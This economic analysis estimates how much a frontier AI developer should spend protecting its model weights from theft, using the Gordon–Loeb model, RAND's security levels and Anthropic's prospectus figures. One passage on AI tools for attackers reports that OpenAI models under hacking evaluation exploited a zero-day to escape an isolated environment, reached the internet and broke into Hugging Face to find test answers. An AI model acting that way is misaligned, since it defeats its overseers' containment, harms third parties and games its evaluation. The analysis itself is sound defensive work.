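RAND's score for a single step can be far from v, because a theft may take several steps. Suppose a thief has to exploit a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about), then expand the access this gives, and finally use exposed credentials. If we take the midpoint of each of RAND's ranges and treat the steps as independent, an opportunistic professional would complete all three 7.5 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), a syndicate 44 percent, and a standard state operation 73 percent.

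Most companies have more than one such chain leading to their weights. If there are three independent chains of equal difficulty, the professional's chance rises to 21 percent and the syndicate's to 83 percent. Nobody outside the company can count the chains, and they are unlikely to be fully independent, so the same scores could correspond to a wide range of vulnerabilities.

The definitions of the security levels provide a second, cruder estimate. A system at SL3 should stop most attacks by syndicates and insiders, so v is below one half for those attackers. A system that also stopped most standard state operations (OC4) would qualify as SL4, so v for OC4 is above one half if the system only reaches SL3.

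This reasoning only helps a developer that knows its real security level. The measures listed for each level are RAND's best estimate of the minimum needed to reach it, and the experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. If a developer had implemented every SL3 measure, v against the strongest attackers could be below one half or close to 1, depending on which experts are right.

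### Combining several attackers

If attackers of class i make an attempt with probability t_i and succeed with probability v_i, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

p = 1 − Π(1 − t_i v_i)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all classes together. The table applies this to invented figures that respect the definitions of the levels. It leaves out amateurs, whom a developer at SL2 or above should almost always stop.

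| Attacker class | Chance of an attempt (t) | Success at SL2 | Success at SL3 | Success at SL4 | Success at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| OC3 | 30% | 60% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| OC4 | 10% | 90% | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| OC5 | 2% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| **At least one theft** | | **32.7%** | **15.2%** | **5.7%** | **1.5%** |

The Gordon–Loeb model would describe the developer at SL3 with two numbers, the chance that someone attempts a theft and the chance v that an attempt succeeds. The first is 88 percent, so v has to be 17 percent to give the same 15.2 percent chance of theft. Both numbers are correct, but the 17 percent doesn't show that an ordinary state operation would have an 80 percent chance of succeeding.

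Adding the products t_i v_i gives 16.1 percent instead of 15.2, because the sum counts a year with two thefts twice. The sum is the right figure if each thief does separate damage, and the formula's 15.2 percent is right if the first theft does all the damage.

States account for 30 percent of the summed risk at SL2, 62 percent at SL3 and 72 percent at SL4. After a developer improves its security, most of the remaining risk therefore comes from states, the attackers about whom the evidence is poorest. The 15.2 percent at SL3 does not conflict with the 13.9 percent limit from the public record, because most of the SL3 risk is theft by states, which might never become public.

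### The security levels as points on a curve

Each security level pairs an amount of spending with a chance of theft, so each level can serve as a point on the breach function. In the invented example, moving from SL2 to SL3 removes 53 percent of the combined risk, moving from SL3 to SL4 removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, and moving from SL4 to SL5 removes 74 percent of what is left after that.

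The 37 percent ceiling can still hold even though these percentages rise, because log-convexity concerns the percentage removed per dollar, and each level costs more than the one below it. A curve through the four points can be log-convex if the step to SL4 costs at least 1.3 times as much as the step to SL3, and the step to SL5 costs at least 1.4 times as much as the step to SL4. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, so both conditions are plausible.

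For standard state operations alone, the step to SL3 lowers the chance of success only from 90 to 80 percent, while the step to SL4 lowers it from 80 to 25 percent. Here the step to SL4 would have to cost about ten times as much as the step to SL3. A developer mainly concerned about theft by a state is therefore much more likely than a developer equally concerned about all thieves to have a breach function that puts optimal spending above the 37 percent ceiling.

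For a company already at SL3, only the part of the curve beyond SL3 matters, and whether the 37 percent ceiling holds may depend on whether a half-finished SL4 lowers the risk at all. If it doesn't, the company faces an all-or-nothing purchase that removes 63 percent of its risk and could pay for itself at any price up to 63 percent of the expected loss. If each part of the programme lowers the risk in proportion to its cost, the ceiling may hold.

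### Why stopping criminals may barely slow a state

RAND's defences work in two ways, and they have opposite effects on the shape of the curve.

Some security measures are layers that a thief has to get through one after another. The recommended number of independent layers is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a strong attacker gets through any one layer 70 percent of the time, 49 percent of attempts get through two layers, 24 percent get through four and 6 percent get through eight. If each layer also costs the same, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls exponentially with spending, as in Gordon–Loeb's class II, for which the 37 percent ceiling holds.

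Other defences block separate routes of attack. RAND groups its 38 attack methods into nine categories, such as stolen credentials, physical access and human agents, and warns that investing more against one category does not make up for gaps in another. Suppose each category gives a state an independent 30 percent chance of stealing the weights, and a thorough programme cuts this to 3 percent for one category at a time.

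| Categories secured | Chance that a state succeeds | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | – |
| 3 | 89% | 7% |
| 6 | 71% | 20% |
| 9 | 24% | 66% |

If each category costs the same, the first third of the budget barely lowers the chance that a state steals the weights, and most of the reduction comes from the last third. The complete programme would be worth buying at up to 75 percent of the expected loss from a state attacker. An opportunistic professional has few workable routes, so closing two or three of them removes most of that danger. The combined curve can therefore fall steeply at first, as spending shuts out criminals, then flatten, and fall again only when the defences against states are nearly complete.

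Real defences mix layers and routes, and nobody knows in what proportion. The experts RAND consulted agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which of them reduce the risk most, and the shape of the curve between levels depends on the latter.

A limit on how fast data can leave the servers is a partial exception, because it works against several routes at once. At 1 megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file takes 23 days to copy, which gives the defenders time to notice. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Their value also depends on the size of the file. If a thief can compress it tenfold, copying takes just over two days, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes this kind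 of theft more feasible.

### What the levels cost

No one appears to have published a dollar estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5. The evidence on cost mostly describes what a company would have to build and give up.

| Level | Main additions | Evidence on cost and time |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Very limited access to the weights, restrictive software for using them, a programme against insiders, regular attacks by a hired elite team | The matching level for research know-how is probably achievable within ordinary corporate structures |
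| SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors, a team that can find zero-days itself | Much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and possibly changes to how data centres are set up |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable sources | Not achievable when RAND wrote in 2024; needs new equipment and probably government help |

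Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were writing about know-how when they made the judgment about ordinary corporate structures. They expect security at the top two levels to conflict less with productivity for weights than for know-how, because a company can lock up a file more easily than it can restrict conversations. They also advise companies that might eventually need those levels to start planning now for the slowest parts, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, because full implementation could be years away.

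*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares security rules in seven American frameworks, from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts. It too reaches a qualitative conclusion, that mandatory standards strong enough to defend against states could impose steep costs on the industry.

Much of this cost would not appear in a security budget. If a hypothetical developer spends $5 billion a year on research, and stricter controls slow the work by 5 percent, the slowdown costs about $250 million a year, not counting any advantage lost to competitors. The z in the Gordon–Loeb model has to include this sum because the developer gives it up to lower the chance of theft.

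The size of the slowdown is disputed. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Better software could reduce the slowdown by letting researchers run and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights. A developer that built such software early would pay less for the same level of security, so the cost of a given level varies between companies.

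A single-period model also leaves out the delay between spending and protection. If SL4 takes three years to build, a developer that starts today pays for three years while its vulnerability to states barely changes. The protection then covers a later generation of AI models, whose theft would cause a different loss.

### Breach functions fitted to ordinary organisations

It would be difficult for a developer to borrow a breach function from companies that have one, such as the Japanese firms in the email-virus study, which favoured class II over class I. Email viruses hit many similar firms often and indiscriminately, so a researcher can compare the number of infections at firms that spend different amounts. But there are only a few frontier developers, they have no confirmed thefts to count, and the thieves who matter most choose their target and study it first.

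A fitted curve is also unreliable outside the range of spending used to fit it. Suppose a developer knows that v is 40 percent and that the first $10 million of added spending halves it. A class I curve with β = 1 and a class II curve both fit these facts exactly. At $100 million of added spending, the remaining vulnerability is 3.6 percent on the class I curve and 0.04 percent on the class II curve, about one-ninetieth as much.

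The choice of curve affects the best budget less than it affects the remaining risk, at least for moderate losses. If L is $1 billion, the best budget is $53 million under the class I curve and $48 million under the class II curve. But at those budgets, an attempt succeeds 6.3 percent of the time under class I and 1.4 percent under class II. A developer using the wrong curve could therefore choose a sensible budget and still be badly mistaken about how safe the weights are. If L is $10 billion, the budgets also differ widely, at $190 million under class I and $81 million under class II.

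When there are separate routes to the weights, the chance of theft can plateau as security spending rises. Detecting these plateaus would require measuring the chance that state-level attackers succeed at several levels of security spending.

Simulated attacks are the nearest substitute for such data. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes ongoing tests by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. If 20 independent attempts by such a team all fail, the zero-event formula puts the upper limit on its chance of success per attempt at 13.9 percent. This would be much better evidence than 20 years without a known theft, because the developer knows that the attempts took place. But the limit applies only to attackers no better than the team, and a hired team does not extort employees or spend years placing an agent in the company.

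### AI tools for attackers and defenders

RAND marked seven of its 38 methods as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and most attacks on AI software. Two years later, there is direct evidence that AI systems can carry out several of the steps in its assessment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that, according to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

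The Hugging Face breach went further, because the models chose and carried out the steps themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment it described as highly isolated, with one permitted opening for installing software packages. OpenAI reported that the models found a zero-day in the software that controlled this opening, expanded their access and moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then used stolen credentials and more zero-days to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test.

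In 2024, RAND estimated that an amateur had at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and an opportunistic professional 20 to 40 percent. If a lone attacker with an AI model can match a syndicate at every step, the chance of completing the three-step chain described earlier rises from 7.5 to 44 percent. In the invented example of several attackers, the yearly chance of theft at SL3 rises from 15.2 to 24.2 percent if OC2 attackers have the same success rate as OC3 attackers. The developer could then no longer treat frequent, low-budget attackers as a minor part of the risk, even though its defences had not changed.

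We can't measure that shift from the breach, because one successful episode does not give a success rate. Neither target was built to protect weights. OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, as ITPro reported, and few criminals would have such models. But the models started inside a frontier developer's own network. A developer that runs capable AI agents near its weights therefore has to consider them as possible insiders, and RAND's defences address insider threats only from SL3 upwards.

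Defenders can use the same abilities. OpenAI told the software's vendor about the flaw and, according to ITPro, gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models to help strengthen Hugging Face's defences. RAND already expects a security team to be able to find zero-days at SL4 and to search for them actively at SL5. This work now requires rare specialists. If AI makes it cheaper, each dollar of security spending removes more risk.

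The best budget could rise or fall. A higher v raises it, since there is more expected loss to prevent. In class I with β = 1, more productive defences raise the budget only while the first dollar prevents less than $4 of expected loss. Above that point they lower it, because the developer can reach the same safety for less money. AI will also change how the routes compare, since it can search code for flaws much more easily than it can stop an employee from taking a bribe. If a developer uses AI to close the software routes, more of its remaining risk may come from people and buildings, where protection is no cheaper than before.

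## Estimating what a developer loses and what a thief gains

The expected loss also depends on λ, the loss given theft. After a theft, the developer can still run the model, sell access to it and build the next one from it, but no longer has exclusive control. So λ is the profit the developer loses by losing exclusivity, plus the cost of dealing with the theft.

The cost of training the model is not part of λ, because the developer paid it before the theft and does not have to pay it again. The exception is when the attacker also destroys every copy the developer has, but that is sabotage, which backups protect against. If a theft costs a developer 2 percent of its sales, the developer loses the profit on those sales, whether training cost $10 million or $10 billion. Training cost does give a rough lower limit on what the developer expected to earn from the model, since the developer would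 not otherwise have trained it, but a theft takes away only part of those earnings.

Training cost belongs in the estimate of the thief's gain because the thief avoids that expense.

### What the developer can lose

| Loss | How it arises | What the developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced sales | Customers switch to the stolen copy, or the developer cuts prices to keep them | Profit per sale, but not the share of sales at risk |
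| Shorter lead | A rival uses the stolen model to build its own next model sooner | Roughly, from how long rivals took to match earlier models |
| Response and rebuilding | Investigation, new credentials and servers, interrupted research | Most of it |
| Customers and regulators | Lost trust, lawsuits, fines, delayed releases | Very little in advance |

The cost of the response could be as large as the lost sales. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from these accounts that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $228 million a week. If a theft forced Anthropic to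 stop this work for two weeks while it checked its systems, the idle computers would cost about $456 million. Anthropic could recover some of that by selling the capacity, because it runs all its computing as one shared pool and says customers want more than it can supply.

The last row of the table is the hardest to estimate. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors that states, insiders or people hired under a false identity could gain access to its models and other intellectual property. It also warns that people could sue it over harm its models cause, but it doesn't put a dollar figure on either risk.

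### A formula for displaced profit

For displaced sales, a simple estimate is

λ = q · m · T

where q is the share of profit that the stolen copy displaces, m is the developer's yearly gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers), and T is the number of years until rivals would have matched the model anyway. After that, a copy of the weights no longer offers customers anything they could not get elsewhere.

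As an illustration, suppose m is $20 billion, q is 5 percent and T is four months, or a third of a year. Then λ = 0.05 × $20 billion × 1/3, which is about $0.33 billion. With the same q and T, a developer that suffered such a theft every year would lose 1.7 percent of its gross profit.

The share q has to cover price cuts as well as lost customers. If a developer whose profit is two-thirds of its revenue cuts all its prices by 5 percent to keep its customers, its profit falls by 7.5 percent even if none of them leave.

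The formula leaves out incident response, regulatory action and any effect on later models. It also assumes that customers come back once rivals have caught up. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is 900 percent, meaning existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. If a customer leaves during those four months and stays away, the developer could lose much more revenue than the customer was paying at the time.

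### Checking the inputs against Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves 85 percent of revenue, or $27.8 billion at a yearly rate. Subtracting marketing and fees to sales partners as well leaves 66 percent, or $21.5 billion a year, close to the illustrative $20 billion.

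The right margin depends on which costs disappear when a sale is lost. Partner fees mostly do, but research spending doesn't. OnlyCFO suggests counting some research spending as a cost of revenue because the models need replacing so often. Counting half of it would lower Anthropic's gross margin to about 55.5 percent. That margin is reasonable for comparing Anthropic with other software companies, but it would understate the loss from theft.

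Even the cost of serving customers may not fall when sales do. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70 percent of which, by value, Anthropic cannot cancel. If it has to pay for the computers anyway, a lost sale costs it more than 66 cents on the dollar. But if other customers are waiting for the same capacity, Anthropic can sell to them instead and lose very little.

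The profit at stake also changes quickly. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) puts it at $16.96 billion for the third. The table applies the 66 percent margin to all three quarters and leaves q and T unchanged.

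| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | m, as a yearly rate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $12bn | $0.21bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | $31bn | $0.51bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | $45bn | $0.75bn |

An estimate of λ from the spring would therefore have been far too low by the autumn. A developer that sets its security budget once a year should base λ on the profit it expects over the coming year.

Two kinds of evidence help estimate T. The first is how long a model stays worth paying for. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's statement that over 80 percent of its revenue from July through September 2026 came from models released since the start of April. A thief who steals a model partway through such a short commercial life has only a few months left to compete with it.

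The other is how far behind the alternatives are. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, cites expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. This lag matters because Chinese companies often release their weights for anyone to use. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as still behind the American frontier but good enough to suggest that China might be catching up. T is measured from the theft, not the model's release, so a lag of eight months and a theft four months after release give the illustrative four months.

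The right lag also depends on what the thief does with the weights. If the thief publishes them, the stolen model competes as a free download until an equally good open-weight model appears. If a rival company secretly sells access to the model, the developer's advantage ends as soon as any other company sells something as good, which may happen long before an equally good open-weight model appears.

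There is no comparable evidence for q. The 2023 leak from Meta provides none, because Meta was giving that model to researchers and had no sales to lose. Tully reports that 11,900 enterprises each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, and large companies seem unlikely to risk a lawsuit by running a stolen model. Individuals, small firms and customers in countries where the developer can't enforce its rights might be less cautious. The 5 percent figure is a guess, and 1 or 20 percent would also be defensible.

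These uncertainties multiply. With m at $20 billion, q at 1 percent and T at two months, λ is $33 million. With m at $45 billion, q at 20 percent and T at nine months, λ is $6.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

### Reasons the loss could be larger

The formula works best for a model that is already on sale. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the more important targets, including future products still in testing and specialised models for AI research. The formula needs only a modest adjustment for a future product. If rivals take eight months to match a model after its release, stealing it just before release instead of four months afterwards doubles T and raises λ from $0.33 billion to $0.67 billion. The thief might also reach some customers first.

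Stealing a model that speeds up AI research could cause a much larger loss, because the thief could use it to build its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build such AI. If the company lost its lead for two years because of a theft, and the lead was worth 20 percent of a $45 billion yearly profit, the loss λ would be $18 billion.

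Another way to estimate this loss is to ask how much the theft reduces the company's chance of survival. If it raises by one percentage point the chance that a company worth $1.5 trillion becomes worthless, the expected loss is $15 billion, 45 times the illustrative λ. Nobody can measure so small a change, but a developer that believes its own business plan should not assume it is zero.

Both figures apply only if the thief can make good use of the stolen model. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in total. A company with DeepSeek's computing power could not get the same acceleration from the same weights. Most developers with enough computing power are other American companies, which would face serious legal risk if they used a stolen model.

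Someone who steals weights may also steal the methods used to train them, since an intruder who has reached the weights has probably passed through systems that hold code and research documents. These methods can stay useful for several generations of models, so their T is longer. In the Gordon–Loeb model, they are a separate body of information with their own λ, and a developer should count both losses when the same security measure protects both. But the developer should not attribute the whole loss to the weights, because thieves can take the methods without them. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

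### Reasons the loss could be smaller

A thief still has to pay to run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training and instead use far more for inference, the computation a model does each time it answers a question. In that case, stolen weights save the thief only the cost of training an older type of model. Ord estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a saving of $1 billion shrinks to $630 million after four months and $250 million after a year. A thief who wanted to use the model on a large scale would spend much more on inference than it had saved on training.

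Anthropic's accounts do not fit the first part of this scenario. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Some of that internal computing may also be inference, because developers can run existing models to produce training data for new ones, as Ord discusses. But Anthropic was still spending heavily on development, and a thief who copied its weights would avoid much of that expense.

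Running costs may also be a weaker barrier than they look. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so a thief whose costs were three times as high would spend 45 cents and could still charge less than Anthropic. The Cipher Brief adds that a thief could use distillation to transfer a stolen model's abilities to a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

A shortage of chips limits the thief more than the price of running them does. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Running a model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training one, but a company with only 16,000 could not take many customers from a large American developer.

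The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer's products improve. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Opus 5.5, cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who had stolen Opus 5 a month earlier would have had to compete with a cheaper model from the same company. A developer that learns of a theft can also release its next model early, if that model is ready.

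Finally, λ should include only the damage that theft adds to what competitors can already do. They can use open-weight models legally, pay for access to the original, or train on its answers, which is called distillation. In July 2026 senior American officials called distillation "stealing", but Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from it. Distillation reduces λ only for released models, because a rival can't query an unreleased one.

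### Why the company's valuation is a poor substitute

Treating the weights as worth some large part of the company is a poor substitute for these estimates. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that its value rose to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

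Most of that value would survive a theft. It reflects the profits investors expect from future models, along with staff, customers, computing contracts and, at the end of September, $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The weights that a thief can copy today will contribute profit for perhaps another four months. Even if the thief took every sale during that time, the developer would lose $6.7 billion if m is $20 billion, or $15 billion (1 percent of $1.5 trillion) if m is $45 billion.

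Valuations also move too much to reveal a loss of this size. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, after the company disclosed some of its finances. No theft was involved, and the change was about 1,500 times the illustrative λ. If a real theft became public, the change in the share price would reflect worries about security and regulation, and other news that day, as well as the value of the lost weights.

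Valuation does matter if a theft can change which company wins in the long run, as in the calculation based on a one-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. The share price gives the company's value, but that calculation also needs an estimate of how much the theft changes the chance of survival.

Investors pay to train frontier models even though foreign governments may be able to steal a model soon after a company trains it. They may not expect a theft, or they may expect one and think it would cost the company little, because the model will soon be out of date, the thief lacks chips, and large customers will not buy stolen goods. The investment is consistent with either belief, since investors care about the chance of theft multiplied by the loss from it. They may also be wrong about the chance, the loss, or both.

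Companies that publish their weights provide some support for the second answer. They give up exclusivity and still find investors, who evidently expect to earn money from something other than secret weights, such as hosting the model, attracting customers or building the next one. A company that charges high prices for exclusive access depends more on secrecy, so the comparison does not show that its λ is small.

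### What the thief gains

The thief's gain, G, is what a successful theft is worth to the thief before subtracting the cost of the attack. G is the smaller of two amounts. The first is what the thief can get from using or selling the model, minus the cost of running it. The second is the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same ability, which limits G because the thief could pay that instead of stealing the model.

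For a criminal, G may be below λ. Criminals who want an AI model for fraud or hacking can download an open-weight one, so a stolen model is worth to them only its advantage over that one. Selling the weights might bring in more, but few buyers have the chips to run a frontier model, and each buyer can resell it. A ransom is limited by the developer's loss and by trust, because a thief cannot prove that no copies remain. If λ is $0.33 billion and the developer thinks there is an even chance that the thief will keep a promise not to use or sell the weights, it should pay no more than $0.17 billion. Someone who publishes the weights out of conviction gains no money but may cause a large loss.

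A rival firm gains mainly by avoiding research and training costs. The Cipher Brief cites Huawei as a precedent, which the US Justice Department accused in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. If a stolen model spared a rival half of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal computing in six months, the rival would save about $3 billion. If the rival got the weights four months after release, and the cost of matching them fell at Ord's fourfold yearly rate, the saving would be about $1.9 billion. This is more than five times the illustrative λ, before the rival sells anything. The rival may also sell the model in markets where the developer does no business, which adds to G and costs the developer nothing.

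For a state, the second limit may hardly apply. Liang expected the chip shortage to last at least three years, so China may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price in time for it to matter. The state then gains whatever using the model is worth to it. The Cipher Brief lists uses including finding zero-days, writing malware that is harder to detect, strengthening the military and speeding up the country's own AI research. The chip shortage reduces these gains less than commercial ones, because a hacking unit needs far fewer copies of a model than a company with millions of customers.

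One way to estimate the thief's gain, G, is by what a government would pay to have its AI programme further ahead. If it spends $50 billion a year on the programme, an invented figure, and the stolen model saves four months of work, G is $16.7 billion. The developer's loss, λ, might be only $0.07 billion, because a government that keeps the model secret and uses it for intelligence displaces few sales, so q might be 1 percent.

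| Thief | Use of the weights | Thief's gain (G) | Developer's loss (λ) | G divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Sells a copy to a competitor for an assumed $100 million | $0.1bn | $0.33bn | 0.3 |
| Rival firm | Avoids part of its research and training costs | $1.9bn | $0.33bn | 5.6 |
| State | Brings its own programme forward by four months | $16.7bn | $0.07bn | 250 |

All the figures in the table are illustrative, and the state's gain is the most speculative. G can far exceed λ because most of what a state gains is not profit taken from the developer. Anthropic would never have earned money from a foreign army's use of its model, so its loss does not include the value of that use.

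The thief who gains most may therefore cost the developer least, in which case a developer that budgets only for its own loss will give the least weight to the most motivated attackers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Several of the team work for Irregular, a security firm that acknowledges it could profit from the recommendations. Still, a large gap between G and λ would leave some measures without a commercial justification, because the developer would have to resist attacks worth billions of dollars to a state in order to protect about $70 million of its own profit.

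## A worked calculation of the ceiling for one developer

This calculation covers one hypothetical developer for one year. The chance of an attempt to steal its weights is 50 percent (t = 0.5), the chance that an attempt would succeed is 40 percent (v = 0.4), and a theft would cost the developer $10 billion (λ). These are illustrative figures from the wide ranges in the two estimation sections. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 20 percent yearly chance of theft, which lies between the invented figures for SL2 and SL3. The $10 billion loss is about 30 times the earlier estimate of $0.33 billion for displaced profit, but less than the $15 billion or more that a theft might cost if it changed which company wins in the long run.

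### The baseline

The potential loss L is tλ, or $5 billion, and the expected loss vL is 0.4 × $5 billion, or $2 billion. Dividing the expected loss by e gives a ceiling of $736 million.

The best budget depends on the breach function. For class I with β = 1, suppose α is 2 per billion dollars, so that the first $500 million halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. These are the numbers of the earlier design file with every dollar amount multiplied by a thousand, so the first dollar again prevents $4 of expected loss, and the best budget is

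ẑ = (√4 − 1)/2 = 0.5, or $500 million

For class II, suppose α is 1.483 per billion dollars. The first dollar then prevents 1.483 × 0.4 × 5 × 0.916 = $2.72 of expected loss, where 0.916 is −ln 0.4. The best budget is

ẑ = ln(2.72)/(1.483 × 0.916) = 0.736, or $736 million

| | No added spending | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best budget | – | $500m | $736m |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 40% | 20% | 14.7% |
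| Chance of a theft in the year | 20% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Expected loss that remains | $2.00bn | $1.00bn | $0.74bn |
| Spending plus remaining loss | $2.00bn | $1.50bn | $1.47bn |

The class II budget equals the ceiling only because α is set to 1.483, the value that produces that result at this loss. The value used for class I also gives that class its largest possible share, 25 percent. No evidence supports either value, and almost any other would give a smaller share. Halving an attack's chance of success costs $500 million on one curve and $510 million on the other, so the two nearly agree on the effect of early spending.

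A developer that is unsure which curve is right loses little by guessing. If it spends $500 million and class II is right, its total cost is $42 million above the minimum. The opposite mistake costs $45 million.

This calculation assumes that attackers make the same effort whatever the developer spends. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, a defender may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss when the attacker reacts to the defender's spending.

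### Three possible losses

The next table varies λ and holds t, v and both curves fixed. The lowest value is the earlier estimate of displaced profit. The highest, $100 billion, is the expected loss from a theft that adds about seven percentage points to the chance that a company worth $1.5 trillion becomes worthless.

| Loss given theft (λ) | Expected loss | Ceiling | Best budget, class I | Best budget, class II | Success chance left (class I / class II) |
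|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33bn | $66m | $24m | $0 | $0 | 40% / 40% |
| $10bn | $2bn | $736m | $500m | $736m | 20% / 14.7% |
| $100bn | $20bn | $7.36bn | $2.66bn | $2.43bn | 6.3% / 1.5% |

If λ is $0.33 billion, the smallest loss considered, the developer should add nothing to its security spending, because the first additional dollar prevents only 13 cents of expected loss under class I and 9 cents under class II. If it treated the ceiling as a target, it would spend $24 million to prevent about $3 million of expected loss. Additional spending becomes worthwhile when λ reaches $2.5 billion under class I and $3.7 billion under class II.

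For a $100 billion loss, the best budget is about 13 percent of the expected loss under class I and 12 percent under class II, because the best budget grows much more slowly than the loss. Under class I, a developer that spent up to the $7.36 billion ceiling would be $2.8 billion worse off than one that spent the best budget of $2.66 billion.

The ceiling is 37 percent of the expected loss, and the expected loss is much more uncertain than the percentage. If the true limit were 50 or even 100 percent, the baseline ceiling would rise from $736 million to $1 billion or $2 billion, at most 2.7 times as high. Across the three values of λ, the ceiling ranges from $24 million to $7.36 billion, a factor of about 300, and the best budget ranges from nothing to more than $2 billion. Whether the right fraction is 25, 37 or 50 percent therefore matters little until the developer has a much better idea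 of what it would lose.

A risk-neutral developer that is unsure of λ should use its average value rather than its most likely one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the loss would be $0.33 billion, a 30 percent chance of $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of $100 billion. The most likely loss justifies no spending. The average loss is $13.2 billion, three-quarters of which comes from the least likely case, and under class I it justifies spending $649 million.

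### A programme that works only when it is finished

Both curves assume that every dollar spent on security slightly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose instead that spending has no effect until it reaches $1.2 billion, when the completed programme cuts v from 40 to 4 percent, perhaps by closing the last unguarded route to the weights.

| Added spending | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
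|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| $0.736bn (the ceiling) | 40% | $2.0bn | $2.74bn |
| $1.2bn | 4% | $0.2bn | $1.4bn |

The best budget is $1.2 billion, or 60 percent of the expected loss. A developer that stayed within the ceiling would do best to spend nothing, and would be $600 million worse off than if it had completed the programme. If spending after completion followed the earlier class I curve from the new starting point, it would cost more than it saved, because the next dollar would prevent only 40 cents of loss.

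The $1.2 billion is a fixed cost, which Gordon and Loeb exclude. Spending it is worthwhile but exceeds the 37 percent ceiling only if λ is between $6.7 billion and $16.3 billion. Below that range, the programme costs more than it saves, so the developer should not start it. Above that range, $1.2 billion is less than 37 percent of the expected loss, and it falls to 6 percent when λ is $100 billion.

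The result also depends on the programme's cost and its chance of success. At the baseline loss, the programme would still be worthwhile if its cost rose to $1.8 billion, 50 percent over plan. If the finished programme might achieve nothing, the developer should go ahead only if it thinks success is at least twice as likely as failure. That condition may be hard to meet, because RAND's experts disagreed about whether even the measures listed for its top two security levels would stop the strongest attackers.

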